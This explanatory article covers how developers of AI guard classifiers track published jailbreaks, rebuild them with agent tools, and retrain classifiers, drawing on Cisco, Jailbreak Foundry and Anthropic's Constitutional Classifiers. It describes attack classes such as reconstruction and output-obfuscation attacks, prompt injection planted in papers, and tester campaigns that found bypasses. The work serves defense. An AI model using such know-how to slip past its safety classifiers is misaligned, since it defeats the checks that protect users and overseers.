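# How Developers of AI Guard Models Find New Jailbreaks and Update Their Classifiers

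## What is a guard model, and why must it keep changing?

A guard model is a classifier that runs beside an AI system's main model, usually a large language model (LLM) like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It labels each input, output or whole exchange as allowed or not allowed. If the label is "not allowed", the surrounding software blocks the message or stops the answer. Developers also train the main model to refuse harmful requests, but people regularly find wordings that defeat this training, and the guard model is meant to catch some of what gets through.

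People find ways past guard models too, so the companies that build them work much like antivirus companies. They collect new attacks, turn them into rules and training data, release a new version and start again. Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from the companies' own accounts of their products.

### Where a guard model sits

The simplest filters match keywords or text patterns. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, separates such rules from trained classifiers and from filters that draw on an LLM's own powers of inference. Llama Guard, which Meta published in 2023, is an LLM that Meta fine-tuned to label inputs and outputs, and *Defensive M2S* (2026) credits it with pioneering what is now the dominant approach. Guard models are small beside the models they protect. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, give 0.6 to 9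 billion parameters as typical; their paper describes the guard model of Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that employs two of the authors. (Vendors often say "guardrail", a wider word that can also take in hand-written rules and the software that acts on the labels.)

An input guard model receives the prompt before the main model does, so it can stop an attack before any answer exists, but it can judge only the prompt's wording. An output guard can judge the answer itself. However, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025), output checks also flag harmful answers that no jailbreak produced, which makes them a poor way to count attacks. Output guards can also stop an answer midway. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do this by rating the text after every token (a word or a piece of one), according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison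 (2026) in *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"*.

Agents, meaning AI systems that call tools and act on a user's behalf, give developers more places to check. *guardscope* (2026) lists components that look for sensitive content in the data passing through tools and others that compare an agent's sequence of actions with rules from a written policy.

### Why it can change faster than the main model, and why it must

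Retraining a frontier LLM is slow and expensive, so the refusal training in deployed models often runs months or more behind the latest jailbreaks, as Piet and colleagues note. A separate classifier is faster to retrain. Sangfor's guard model has 1.7 billion parameters, and Ming and colleagues report that one round of fine-tuning takes about six hours on eight H100 chips. A bad update also does less damage, because it can make the classifier block too much or too little but doesn't change the main model's abilities. Training time is only part of the delay, though. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* that Cisco takes several days to weeks to release a new detection model, because a new version may suddenly block prompts that the old one passed.

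Guard models need updates mainly because of distribution shift, in which the inputs that reach a classifier move away from its training data over time. Attackers share wordings that work and drop those that stop working. Harmless use also changes as people find new things to do with chatbots. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of prompts and then tested it over nine months without updating it. The share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

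Even in theory, developers cannot build a perfect guard for every policy. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers language models that can produce any text of finite length. It proves that a guard, being a computer program, can catch every violation without blocking permissible text if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy. No such algorithm exists for some policies, such as a ban on programs that would ever delete a file. A guard that blocks everything forbidden under such a policy must also block infinitely many permissible outputs. But the proof gives no error rates, and a guard subject to this limit could still make very few mistakes on real traffic. The practical case for constant updates therefore rests on distribution shift and on the observation by Swanda and colleagues that, to their knowledge, attackers can bypass every current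 detection system under some conditions.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce content that its developer has tried to prevent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a glossary and taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classes it as an attack by the system's primary user. Prompt injection here means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to override those of the user or developer. The user is often the victim of this kind of attack, and a guard model that checks only what users type will never receive the hidden instructions.

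In practice, people use these terms inconsistently. Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection more broadly, as any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a trusted party's prompt, and they call the hidden kind "indirect". Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two widely used catalogues of AI attacks, OWASP's list for LLMs and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. A buyer who reads "prompt injection protection" on a product page therefore cannot tell which attacks the product covers.

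Most jailbreaks that people share have two parts, an exploit and a payload. The payload is the harmful request, and the exploit is the reusable text that gets it past the model's refusals. Piet and colleagues write the malicious prompt *x* as *e* ∥ *p*, the exploit *e* joined to the payload *p*. If the exploit works for many different payloads, the jailbreak is universal. This split helps defenders because a classifier that learns to recognise the exploit can stop it with any payload, including ones nobody has tried yet. An analyst can also test a suspicious prompt by extracting the exploit and attaching other requests that the model is known to refuse.

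Even a clear definition of a jailbreak leaves room for dispute, because it depends on what the developer meant to prevent. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, over a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic called the evidence "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that amounted to asking the model to fix software flaws. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the government's report and concluded that the model had worked as intended. A classifier can't settle such a disagreement, because someone first has to define where permitted security work ends.

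### What "zero-day" means here

The term "zero-day" comes from software security, where its definition varies. NIST's *zero day attack* entry covers only attacks on previously unknown vulnerabilities. Google counts flaws that attackers exploited before a public patch existed (The Record, *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*, 2026). By that definition, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 in 2025 and 78 in 2024. The definition from Virginia's state IT agency is broader still, since VITA's *Zero-day (zero-hour) attack or threat* entry includes any flaw that has no available fix.

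These definitions all assume a particular flaw that a vendor can repair, but a guard model has no single flaw like that. It mislabels some inputs, its developer can't list them all in advance, and retraining reduces the errors but also introduces new ones. So the nearest equivalent of "unpatched" is "not covered by the training data and rules", which is roughly how Swanda and colleagues use "zero-day". Three different situations fit that description.

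In the first, which is closest to the NIST meaning, no defender has seen the attack. The developer can't find it in the research literature, and so has to invent it before others do, receive a report of it, or notice it in traffic.

A published attack that the classifier still misses is better called an "n-day" than a zero-day. In software, a zero-day becomes an n-day once it is public, according to TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability*. Attackers and defenders can read the same paper, and the danger lasts until the developer acts on it.

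The remaining case involves no exploit. Ming and colleagues give the example of a bank that notices its guard model letting through requests for help with gambling. The wording is ordinary and only the harm is new to the classifier, so a detector that looks for odd phrasing won't flag them. Piet and colleagues' otherwise useful model of the problem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the mix of prompts changes over time but the correct label of any given prompt does not. When a regulator or a customer forbids a new topic, the correct label for existing prompts on that topic changes from allowed to forbidden.

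Vendors seldom say which of these they mean. Snowflake, a data company, advertises a guardrail that blocks "zero-day style" attempts, including those from "entirely new attack vectors". Swanda and colleagues, who also work for a vendor, write that no known approach can prevent zero-day or novel attacks. Both claims could be partly right, since a classifier often catches a new attack that resembles old ones. But a claim about novel attacks means little without a test on attacks that appeared after the classifier's training data ended.

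### How to read the error rates

Suppose a developer tests a guard model on 1,000 prompts, 100 of them attacks, and then runs it on a million live prompts, of which one in a thousand is an attack. The counts below are invented.

| | Test set | Live traffic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks flagged | 90 | 900 |
| Attacks missed | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 9 | 9,990 |
| Harmless prompts passed | 891 | 989,010 |
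| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 90.9% | 8.3% |
| F1 score | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The false negative rate is the share of attacks that the guard misses, here 10 out of 100. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flags, here 9 out of 900. A developer can always lower one rate by letting the other rise, so either rate alone is not enough to judge a guard. Piet and colleagues therefore fix the false positive rate at 1% and compare the share of attacks that detectors miss. At that setting, Meta's PromptGuard missed 13.1% of attacks.

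Precision is the share of flags that are right, 90 out of 99 in the test. Recall is the share of attacks caught, 90 out of 100. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.90. On live traffic the guard is just as good at telling attacks from harmless prompts, but eleven of every twelve flags are wrong because attacks are rare, so developers want false positive rates far below 1%.

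F1 can also hide a serious fault. An early version of Sangfor's guard model scored 84 out of 100 on role-play attacks, a respectable figure, while Ming and colleagues report that it was blocking 67% of the harmless prompts in the same test. (The figures fit together only if that test held about two attacks for every harmless prompt, which is nothing like live traffic.)

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden result, so it measures the whole system rather than the guard alone. If the main model refuses 6 of the 10 attacks that the guard missed in the test, the rate is 4%. But attackers can try again. If each of 50 independent attempts has a 4% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%.

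### One attack from discovery to monitoring

Suppose an attacker writes a forbidden request in an unusual document format. The request resembles nothing in the guard model's training data, so the guard labels it as allowed.

If a researcher publishes the method, a developer that scans new papers every night, as Cisco does, may find it by the next morning. If nobody publishes it, the developer may still learn of it from its own red team (people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses), an outside tester's report, or customers' traffic.

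An analyst then tests the attack by attaching the exploit to 40 requests that the main model normally refuses. The guard misses 34 of them and the main model answers 22, which confirms that the attack works for more than one kind of harm. It gets high priority among everything that arrived that week because anyone can copy the format without special skill or computing power.

Before the classifier is retrained, the analyst writes a signature, a text pattern that flags the published version of the format. The signature takes effect quickly but does little against someone who rewords the template. A more general defence requires more training data than a few dozen examples, so the developer uses another model to rewrite many harmful requests, and a similar number of harmless ones, in the new format. Without the harmless examples, the classifier could learn to treat the format itself as forbidden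 and start blocking people who use it for ordinary work.

The developer tests the retrained guard on examples of the new attack that were left out of training, on older attacks and on harmless prompts. If the guard catches the new attack but no longer catches an old one, the developer revises it. Once it passes, it enters shadow deployment, where it labels live traffic and the developer records the labels without acting on them. The developer then moves customers over gradually and keeps the old version available in case it has to switch back.

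After release, staff monitor telemetry, which is the inputs, outputs and labels that customers and the law allow them to keep. Within a week, a reworded version of the attack gets through, and a customer complains that the guard is blocking legitimate files in the same format. Both go back to the analysts as new cases.

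## How do developers keep track of published attacks?

Researchers often publish the jailbreaks they discover, but using a paper to improve a guard takes a lot of work. Someone has to find the relevant papers among everything posted each day, decide which ones describe an attack the guard might miss, and turn the description into test prompts. Companies and academic groups now automate much of this.

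### Collecting reports every night

Every night, Cisco's system gathers what its sources have published in the past 24 hours. Swanda and colleagues describe two main kinds of source. One is arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. The system takes papers from its sections on artificial intelligence, language processing and computer security. The other is security feeds, which include research blogs, vulnerability databases and reports from companies that sell threat intelligence. Analysts can also add items by hand, and Cisco's researchers contribute what they find.

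The software removes duplicates, then extracts and summarises the text of each item. It scores each item against a list of the models, applications and attack methods that Cisco considers most important. Frontier models rank high because attackers have more to gain from them. Indirect prompt injection ranks high because attackers use it often and it can do serious damage. Staff can add a temporary priority, for example for 30 or 90 days. Items that score above a threshold join a queue for analysts, and the rest go into an archive.

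When an analyst picks an item from the queue, an LLM drafts a report on it. The draft covers how the attack works, which models it affects, the success rates claimed in the source, and the skills and resources an attacker would need. The LLM also suggests whether a signature could catch the attack. The analyst checks the draft against the original source and looks for harmless prompts that a new rule might block. The analyst also checks whether earlier reports cover a similar attack, since existing protection may be enough. The finished report goes into a searchable internal library.

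Much of what such a scan finds is of no use to a guard model. For example, the June 2024 issue of *AI Cyber Threat Intelligence Roundup*, a monthly digest from the AI security company Robust Intelligence, covers a jailbreak that unfolds over several messages, a way of extracting training data, a public collection of jailbreak prompts and a method of hiding malicious code in a model file. A classifier that reads prompts could help against the first three but cannot help against the last.

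Cisco's filtering gives arXiv a low credibility score because its papers have not passed peer review and some describe attacks that are only theoretical. This is reasonable, but it means that an accurate paper on a serious attack starts lower in the queue than the same finding from a source Cisco trusts more. Swanda and colleagues explain how the system works but don't show how well it works, since they give no figures for how many important papers the scan misses or how long items wait for an analyst.

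### Sorting attacks into a taxonomy

A developer that collects hundreds of reports needs to label them consistently to tell whether a new paper describes a new kind of attack or a variant of a familiar one, and to see which kinds are missing from its training data. Cisco built its taxonomy from OWASP's list, MITRE ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy. Each category points to the matching OWASP and MITRE entries, so security teams can keep using the labels they know. The taxonomy covers harmful content as well as attacks on systems, and analysts revise it when an attack doesn't fit.

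The published version, the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), has four levels. The top three are attackers' objectives, techniques and subtechniques. The lowest is procedures, the specific instructions and tools that people use, which Cisco does not count because they are too numerous and change too quickly. The prompts that reach a guard model are procedures, so a guard could have training data for every listed subtechnique and still miss many wordings.

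Academic taxonomies classify jailbreaks in other ways. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by how they get past a model's safeguards, into families such as impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation. Its list of 50 strategies comes from an earlier version by Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2025). *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) also sorts jailbreaks by how they work but leaves out attacks that take more than one message. (MLCommons is an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks.) *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) instead groups attacks by the weakness in a model's training that they exploit.

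| Taxonomy | Sorts attacks by | Divisions |
|---|---|---|
| *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* | Attacker's goal, then method | 19 objectives, 40 techniques, 112 subtechniques |
| Sorokoletova and colleagues | How the attack gets past safeguards | 7 families, 50 strategies |
| Maple and colleagues | How the attack gets past safeguards, single messages only | 4 families, 8 categories, 17 mechanisms |
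| *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* | Weakness in the model's training | 3 weaknesses, plus a class for mixtures |

The taxonomies' totals are not comparable, because a longer list may only divide the same attacks into finer categories. The taxonomies also treat combined attacks differently. Maple and colleagues assign each attack to its dominant mechanism, which makes it easy to count the mechanisms that a benchmark covers. Sorokoletova and colleagues allow several labels because most of the attacks they collected used several strategies at once. They collected these attacks from 48 master's students in Rome, who each spent two hours trying to break a small Italian-English model. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded.

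Sorokoletova and colleagues then tested whether a taxonomy helps with detection. They showed GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful attacks and asked it whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of the attacks without the taxonomy and 78.0% with the taxonomy in its instructions. But all 91 conversations were attacks, so the experiment can't show whether the taxonomy would also make GPT-5 flag more harmless conversations.

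GPT-5 was much worse at naming the strategies. With the taxonomy, it found on average only 26% of the families that human annotators had marked, compared with 22% without it. Labelling a paper is probably easier than labelling a conversation, since the paper explains its method, but the result is still a good reason to have people check automatic labels, as Cisco does.

### Turning a paper into a working test

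A label identifies the type of attack a paper describes but not how dangerous it is. The paper's reported success rate is a poor guide because, as Maple and colleagues point out, papers differ in their harmful requests, target models and criteria for success. The developer has to run the attack to find out. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers usually rebuild published attacks by hand for this purpose, and that an attack joins a test suite weeks or months after publication.

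Jailbreak Foundry gives most of this job to AI agents. It handles one paper at a time:

1. The software converts the paper to plain text and downloads the authors' code if they have released any.
2. A planner agent writes a specification that lists the steps of the attack, its prompt templates, its settings and their default values.
3. A coder agent turns the specification into a program and tests it until it runs.
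4. An auditor agent compares the program with the specification line by line, without running it. If a step is missing or works differently, the coder revises the program and the auditor checks it again, up to a fixed number of rounds.
5. The software runs the attack under the paper's own conditions, using the same model, the same test set and, where feasible, the same method of judging success. It then subtracts the paper's success rate from the new one.
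6. If the rebuilt attack falls more than 10 percentage points short, another agent, which can work for longer, looks for the cause and attempts one repair. The software keeps the repair unless it makes the result worse.

Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks from 26 papers. A shared library supplies the code that most attacks share, such as the code for sending prompts to a model and recording the answers. On average, only 17.5% of the code behind a rebuilt attack is specific to it. Rebuilding an attack took 28.2 minutes on average, with a range of 3 to 96 minutes. These times include planning, coding and auditing but not the final comparison with the original paper.

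The system was most sensitive to changes in the planner. When Fang and colleagues replaced the planner's model with a weaker one, the success rate of one complex attack fell from 100% to 46%. With no planner at all, it was 94%. The auditor does little to catch a bad plan because it checks the program mainly against the planner's specification, so a program that follows a bad plan faithfully can pass.

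### How close are the rebuilt attacks to the originals?

Across the 30 attacks, the rebuilt version's success rate averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the paper's. The average is this close to zero because misses in opposite directions cancel out. Some rebuilt attacks beat their papers' rates, by a total of 92.5 points, and others fell short, by a total of 84.8. The mean is the 7.7-point difference divided by 30.

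The mean absolute gap, which ignores direction, is more informative. Fang and colleagues put it at 5.7 points, with single results from 16 points below the paper to 20 above. Six of the 30 attacks missed by more than 10 points. (Three of the printed gaps don't match the success rates beside them. Recalculating from the rates leaves the mean at +0.26 and raises the mean absolute gap to 5.9.)

It matters more to a defender when a rebuilt attack succeeds less often than the published one than when it succeeds more often, because a developer who relied on the weaker version would underestimate the attack. For example, one attack that rewords harmful requests succeeded 72% of the time in its paper but only 56% when rebuilt. When the rebuilt version succeeds more often, the test may no longer represent the published attack. The largest increase was for an obfuscation attack, from 68% to 88%, which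 Fang and colleagues attribute partly to stronger retries.

The repair step also raises the mean, because it is used only on attacks that score below their papers' reported results. The six attacks with the largest shortfalls averaged 16.2 points below those results before repair and 7.6 below afterwards. Without those repairs, the overall mean would have been about −1.5. A large difference from the reported result doesn't always mean that the software got the attack's method wrong. Fang and colleagues compared four of the rebuilt programs with the original code by hand, including one that scored 13.5 points above its paper's result, and found the core method intact in all four.

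The sample also favoured the software, because official code was available for 22 of the 30 attacks. By the paper's figures, those 22 averaged about 2 points above the published rates, while the eight built from the text alone averaged about 4.5 points below. In a separate experiment, Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks with and without the code, and the mean success rate fell from 86.3% to 66.5% when the code was missing. The rate for one complex attack fell by 48.6 points. They didn't choose the five at random (some had exceeded their published rates by the most), so the typical loss may be smaller.

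Fang and colleagues also considered only papers that reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests. They left out attacks that use images and attacks that need access to a model's internals. The 28-minute figure therefore applies to text attacks with a standard result to compare against, most of which came with code. A developer who works through all the papers from a random week will probably get slower and less reliable results.

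### Agents that find the papers themselves

Jailbreak Foundry doesn't search for papers. Fang and colleagues tested it on a fixed set published between October 2023 and December 2025, and they list automatic intake of new attacks as future work. An earlier research system, *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), has an agent that searches Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers, for recent work on jailbreaks and scores the results. The agent then builds the attacks that need no access to a model's internals and adds those that pass testing to a library. It also combines ideas from different papers into new attacks.

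At least one vendor, the application security company F5, says it uses agents like this (F5, 2025). A paper on "adversarial poetry", which disguises harmful requests as verse, appeared around 19 or 20 November 2025. According to F5, customers began asking about the attack a few days later, and by then its agents had found the paper, extracted the attack pattern, assessed its impact and added it to a list of attacks to test, all without human help.

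F5 is describing its own product and cites no independent check. One success also doesn't show how many papers the agents miss. Even if the account is accurate, it ends with the poetry attack still waiting to be tested. F5 doesn't claim that it had tested a guard model against the attack, or updated one, when customers asked.

### What the literature leaves out

A literature search misses attacks that researchers haven't written about. People who want to keep using a jailbreak have good reason to keep it private. Others post jailbreaks outside the research literature, as with the prompt collection in Robust Intelligence's digest. Maple and colleagues therefore drew on practitioners' reports and community submissions as well as papers when they chose attacks for their benchmark. Researchers may also never take an interest in a missing rule, as in the earlier example of the bank and gambling.

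Researchers also have to test an attack and write it up before a search can find it, and during those weeks or months other people may discover it too. F5 writes that the poetry attack "resurfaced" in the November paper, which suggests that the idea was older. A nightly search can shorten only the delay after publication, to about a day.

Many published attacks don't work outside their original test conditions. Fang and colleagues ran their 30 rebuilt attacks against ten models, using the same requests and the same judge. Six of the attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.1, including one with a published success rate of 94% on the older GPT-4o. Yet a different attack succeeded against GPT-5.1 94% of the time. Half of the attacks failed completely against OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, but one succeeded 82% of the time. So a developer can't assume that an old attack has stopped working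 just because most others from the same period fail against newer models.

Attacks that disguise the request as code, a database query or another structured document succeeded 65.2% of the time on GPT-5.1 but only 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. The published attacks that deserve attention first therefore depend on the model the guard protects. These rates don't show which attacks a particular guard would catch, because the experiment measured success against main models. To find out, a guard developer would have to run the same prompts through its own classifier.

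Collecting the example prompts from papers can also give false confidence. F5 summarises a test of ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, in which Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 91% of attacks from public sources but only 33.8% of new ones. This is probably because some guard models had trained on the public prompts or very similar ones. If so, a developer that trains its classifier on a paper's examples may see a better score on those examples but gain little protection against new versions of the attack. Tools like Jailbreak Foundry, which can generate new variants, are therefore more useful than a list of old prompts.

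### The same tools in attackers' hands

Fang and colleagues have put their code online, so attackers can use it too. Someone who doesn't understand a paper could use the code to get a working version of its attack in about half an hour. This helps less with the 22 attacks whose authors had already released code than with the other eight, which an attacker would otherwise have to implement from the paper.

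Fang and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that the system "may lower the barrier for misuse", but argue that it works from attacks already public and that faster, more consistent testing helps safety research and authorised red-teaming. They also call for "responsible deployment and release practices" but don't say what those practices should be.

Maple and colleagues, by contrast, publish their taxonomy, scoring rules and pooled results but withhold the prompts, templates and code, and don't name the attacks they used. Approved reviewers can see this material under controlled conditions. Maple and colleagues worry about misuse, and also that developers could train models on public test prompts and improve their scores without making the models safer. As a result, defenders without this access can't rebuild the attacks from the published report.

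Withholding Jailbreak Foundry would probably not have stopped a skilled attacker, since its agents run on commercially available models and the paper describes the method in detail. But releasing it helps less skilled attackers, who can use a rebuilt attack immediately. A defender can use the same program only as a test, and still has to add a rule or retrain the classifier to block the attack.

Attackers could also target the tracking system. Fang and colleagues warn that a paper or code repository may contain hidden instructions for the agents that read it. They suggest treating all this material as untrusted, inspecting repositories in an isolated environment and adding stricter checks between steps, but they leave these defences to future versions. Cisco's LLM also reads text from outside sources, so a planted instruction could distort its draft report, though an analyst compares the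 draft with the original before finalising it.

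## What do a developer's own attack tests find?

Developers also look for unpublished attacks by attacking their own guard models or paying other people to do so. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, are a useful case because Anthropic has published its own test results for several versions.

### The first version

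Anthropic published the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. In an example from Anthropic's blog post about the paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the list allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. An LLM without refusal training writes questions and answers for each item. Software then creates more examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting these in the style of known jailbreaks. When the policy changes, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples.

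Anthropic used this data to train two classifiers. One received only the user's prompt and the other only the model's answer.

The company then paid outsiders to attack a prototype. The 183 active testers each looked for a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so they report the total as "over 3,000" hours. None of the 113 reports the testers submitted showed a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

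However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have released it. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the model's usual refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running it. This version blocked 95% of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks, but the paid testers had attacked only the prototype.

The tests also revealed faults outside the classifiers. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Retraining the classifier could not have fixed this error. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the automatic grader, for example with very long answers that earned points through their length.

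### Two weaknesses and a redesign

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found two types of attack that got past the classifiers. Reconstruction attacks split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and have the model put them back together. Output obfuscation attacks make the model disguise its answer, so that a classifier that receives only the answer does not recognize it as harmful.

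These attacks often make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues found the difference between the two attacks worrying because it suggests that attackers could develop versions that do less damage to the answers.

Anthropic could have added examples of both classes to its training data, which might have helped with disguises that a classifier can recognise from the answer alone, such as standard encodings. But if an answer uses code words that only the prompt explains, the answer may not contain enough information for anyone to label it correctly, however much training data the classifier has.

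So Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Cunningham and colleagues gave their standard input classifier the whole exchange and found that it worked well without special training. The improvement therefore came mainly from giving the classifier more text.

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced, because a larger model now checked every answer. Anthropic reduced this with a two-stage cascade. A small classifier checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total, to a larger classifier that decides whether to block them. A false alarm in the first stage leads only to a second check, so the developer can set that stage to flag exchanges on weak suspicion. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute per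 exchange as the large one. For every 100 exchanges, the first stage uses about as much compute as 33 runs of the large classifier and the second stage as much as 10, so the first stage accounts for roughly 77% of the total.

Anthropic then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. As an LLM processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

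*p* = σ(*W* · *ψ* + *b*)

Here *ψ* is the activations, *W* is the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the main model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

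Training the probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score after every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same paragraph and only one of them turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for that paragraph, even though it is harmless. Anthropic therefore gives more weight in training to the tokens that the probe rates as most harmful. Harmless openings then have little effect on training, while confident false alarms carry a heavy penalty. Training also averages the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't get a whole exchange flagged. In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, almost as few as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller LLMs.

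In the final design, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. This works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. But a probe is fitted to one main model's activations, so the developer has to train a new probe for each model it protects. A vendor that sells guard models to other companies could use a probe only if it had access to the customer's model.

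### What testers found in each version

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that human testers found. An attack counts as one if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. The vulnerability discovery rate is the number of such attacks per thousand of the testers' queries. "Last generation" means Anthropic's rebuilt version of the original two-classifier design.

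| System | Vulnerabilities found | Queries sent | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

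The cost column compares the classifiers with one another. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about the redesign, reports that the overhead fell from 23.7% of the cost of running the main model for the first published version to about 1%.

The same post says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the first paper to 0.05% in the final system. That comparison is too generous because the 0.38% was an increase in refusals, not a total. It was measured on 5,000 conversations, amounted to about 19 extra refusals, and was not statistically significant. Refusals fell by about a third compared with the rebuilt last generation, and the final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two versions before it. The clearest gain from the probe is that it reduces the compute needed.

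The final system's discovery rate is 73% below that of the last generation, but this rate is very uncertain because testers found only one vulnerability in 198,000 queries and an estimated 1,736 hours. At the last generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in that many queries, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time, assuming that finds are independent. The final system is probably more robust, but it is unclear from these results by how much.

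### Why the rate depends on the testers

The vulnerability discovery rate can change even when the guard model hasn't, because a more skilled tester needs fewer queries to find a vulnerability. Anthropic's Anvil, an automated red-teaming system built on Claude and announced in November 2026, is an extreme example. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anvil found its first substantial leak of reasoning information after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200. That is 2.3 finds per thousand requests for Anvil and 0.01 for the experts. The comparison rests on one find each, but the rates differ 235-fold, while those of the best and worst systems in the table differ less than fourfold.

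Incentives also affect what testers find, and Anthropic changed them partway through. For the two-stage cascade and the final system, it raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. It also replaced four of the eight questions, showed testers sample questions with their scoring rules, and stopped charging queries against a limited credit. Seeing the scoring rules probably helped testers and so raised the rate. Free queries may have lowered it, because testers could make more failed attempts for each success. Testers also had less reason to report an attack that answered only six questions, although it would have counted as high-risk.

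Testing time matters because successful attacks are rare. Four attacks on the last generation of classifiers got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours, so a shorter campaign might have missed it. Queries from one person are also far from independent. If someone rewords a bad idea a thousand times, the total grows by a thousand queries, but the developer learns little more than from the first few.

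The rate is still more useful than a raw count, since some systems received three times as many queries as others. The fairest comparisons are between the first two rows of the table and between the last two, because each pair was tested under similar rules. The rate fell by about half between the first two rows and by about two-fifths between the last two. The middle two rows have almost identical rates, but that comparison is less informative because the rules changed between them.

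### What "no universal jailbreak found" means

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system, even when answers needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's. This shows that finding one is hard for people like these testers, not that none exists. Finding none in 1,736 hours is statistically compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an average of one per 580 hours of the same kind of testing, and better testers might need less time.

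The two-stage cascade shows how misleading such a result can be. No tester in Anthropic's paid programme found an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with "substantial effort and automated tools".

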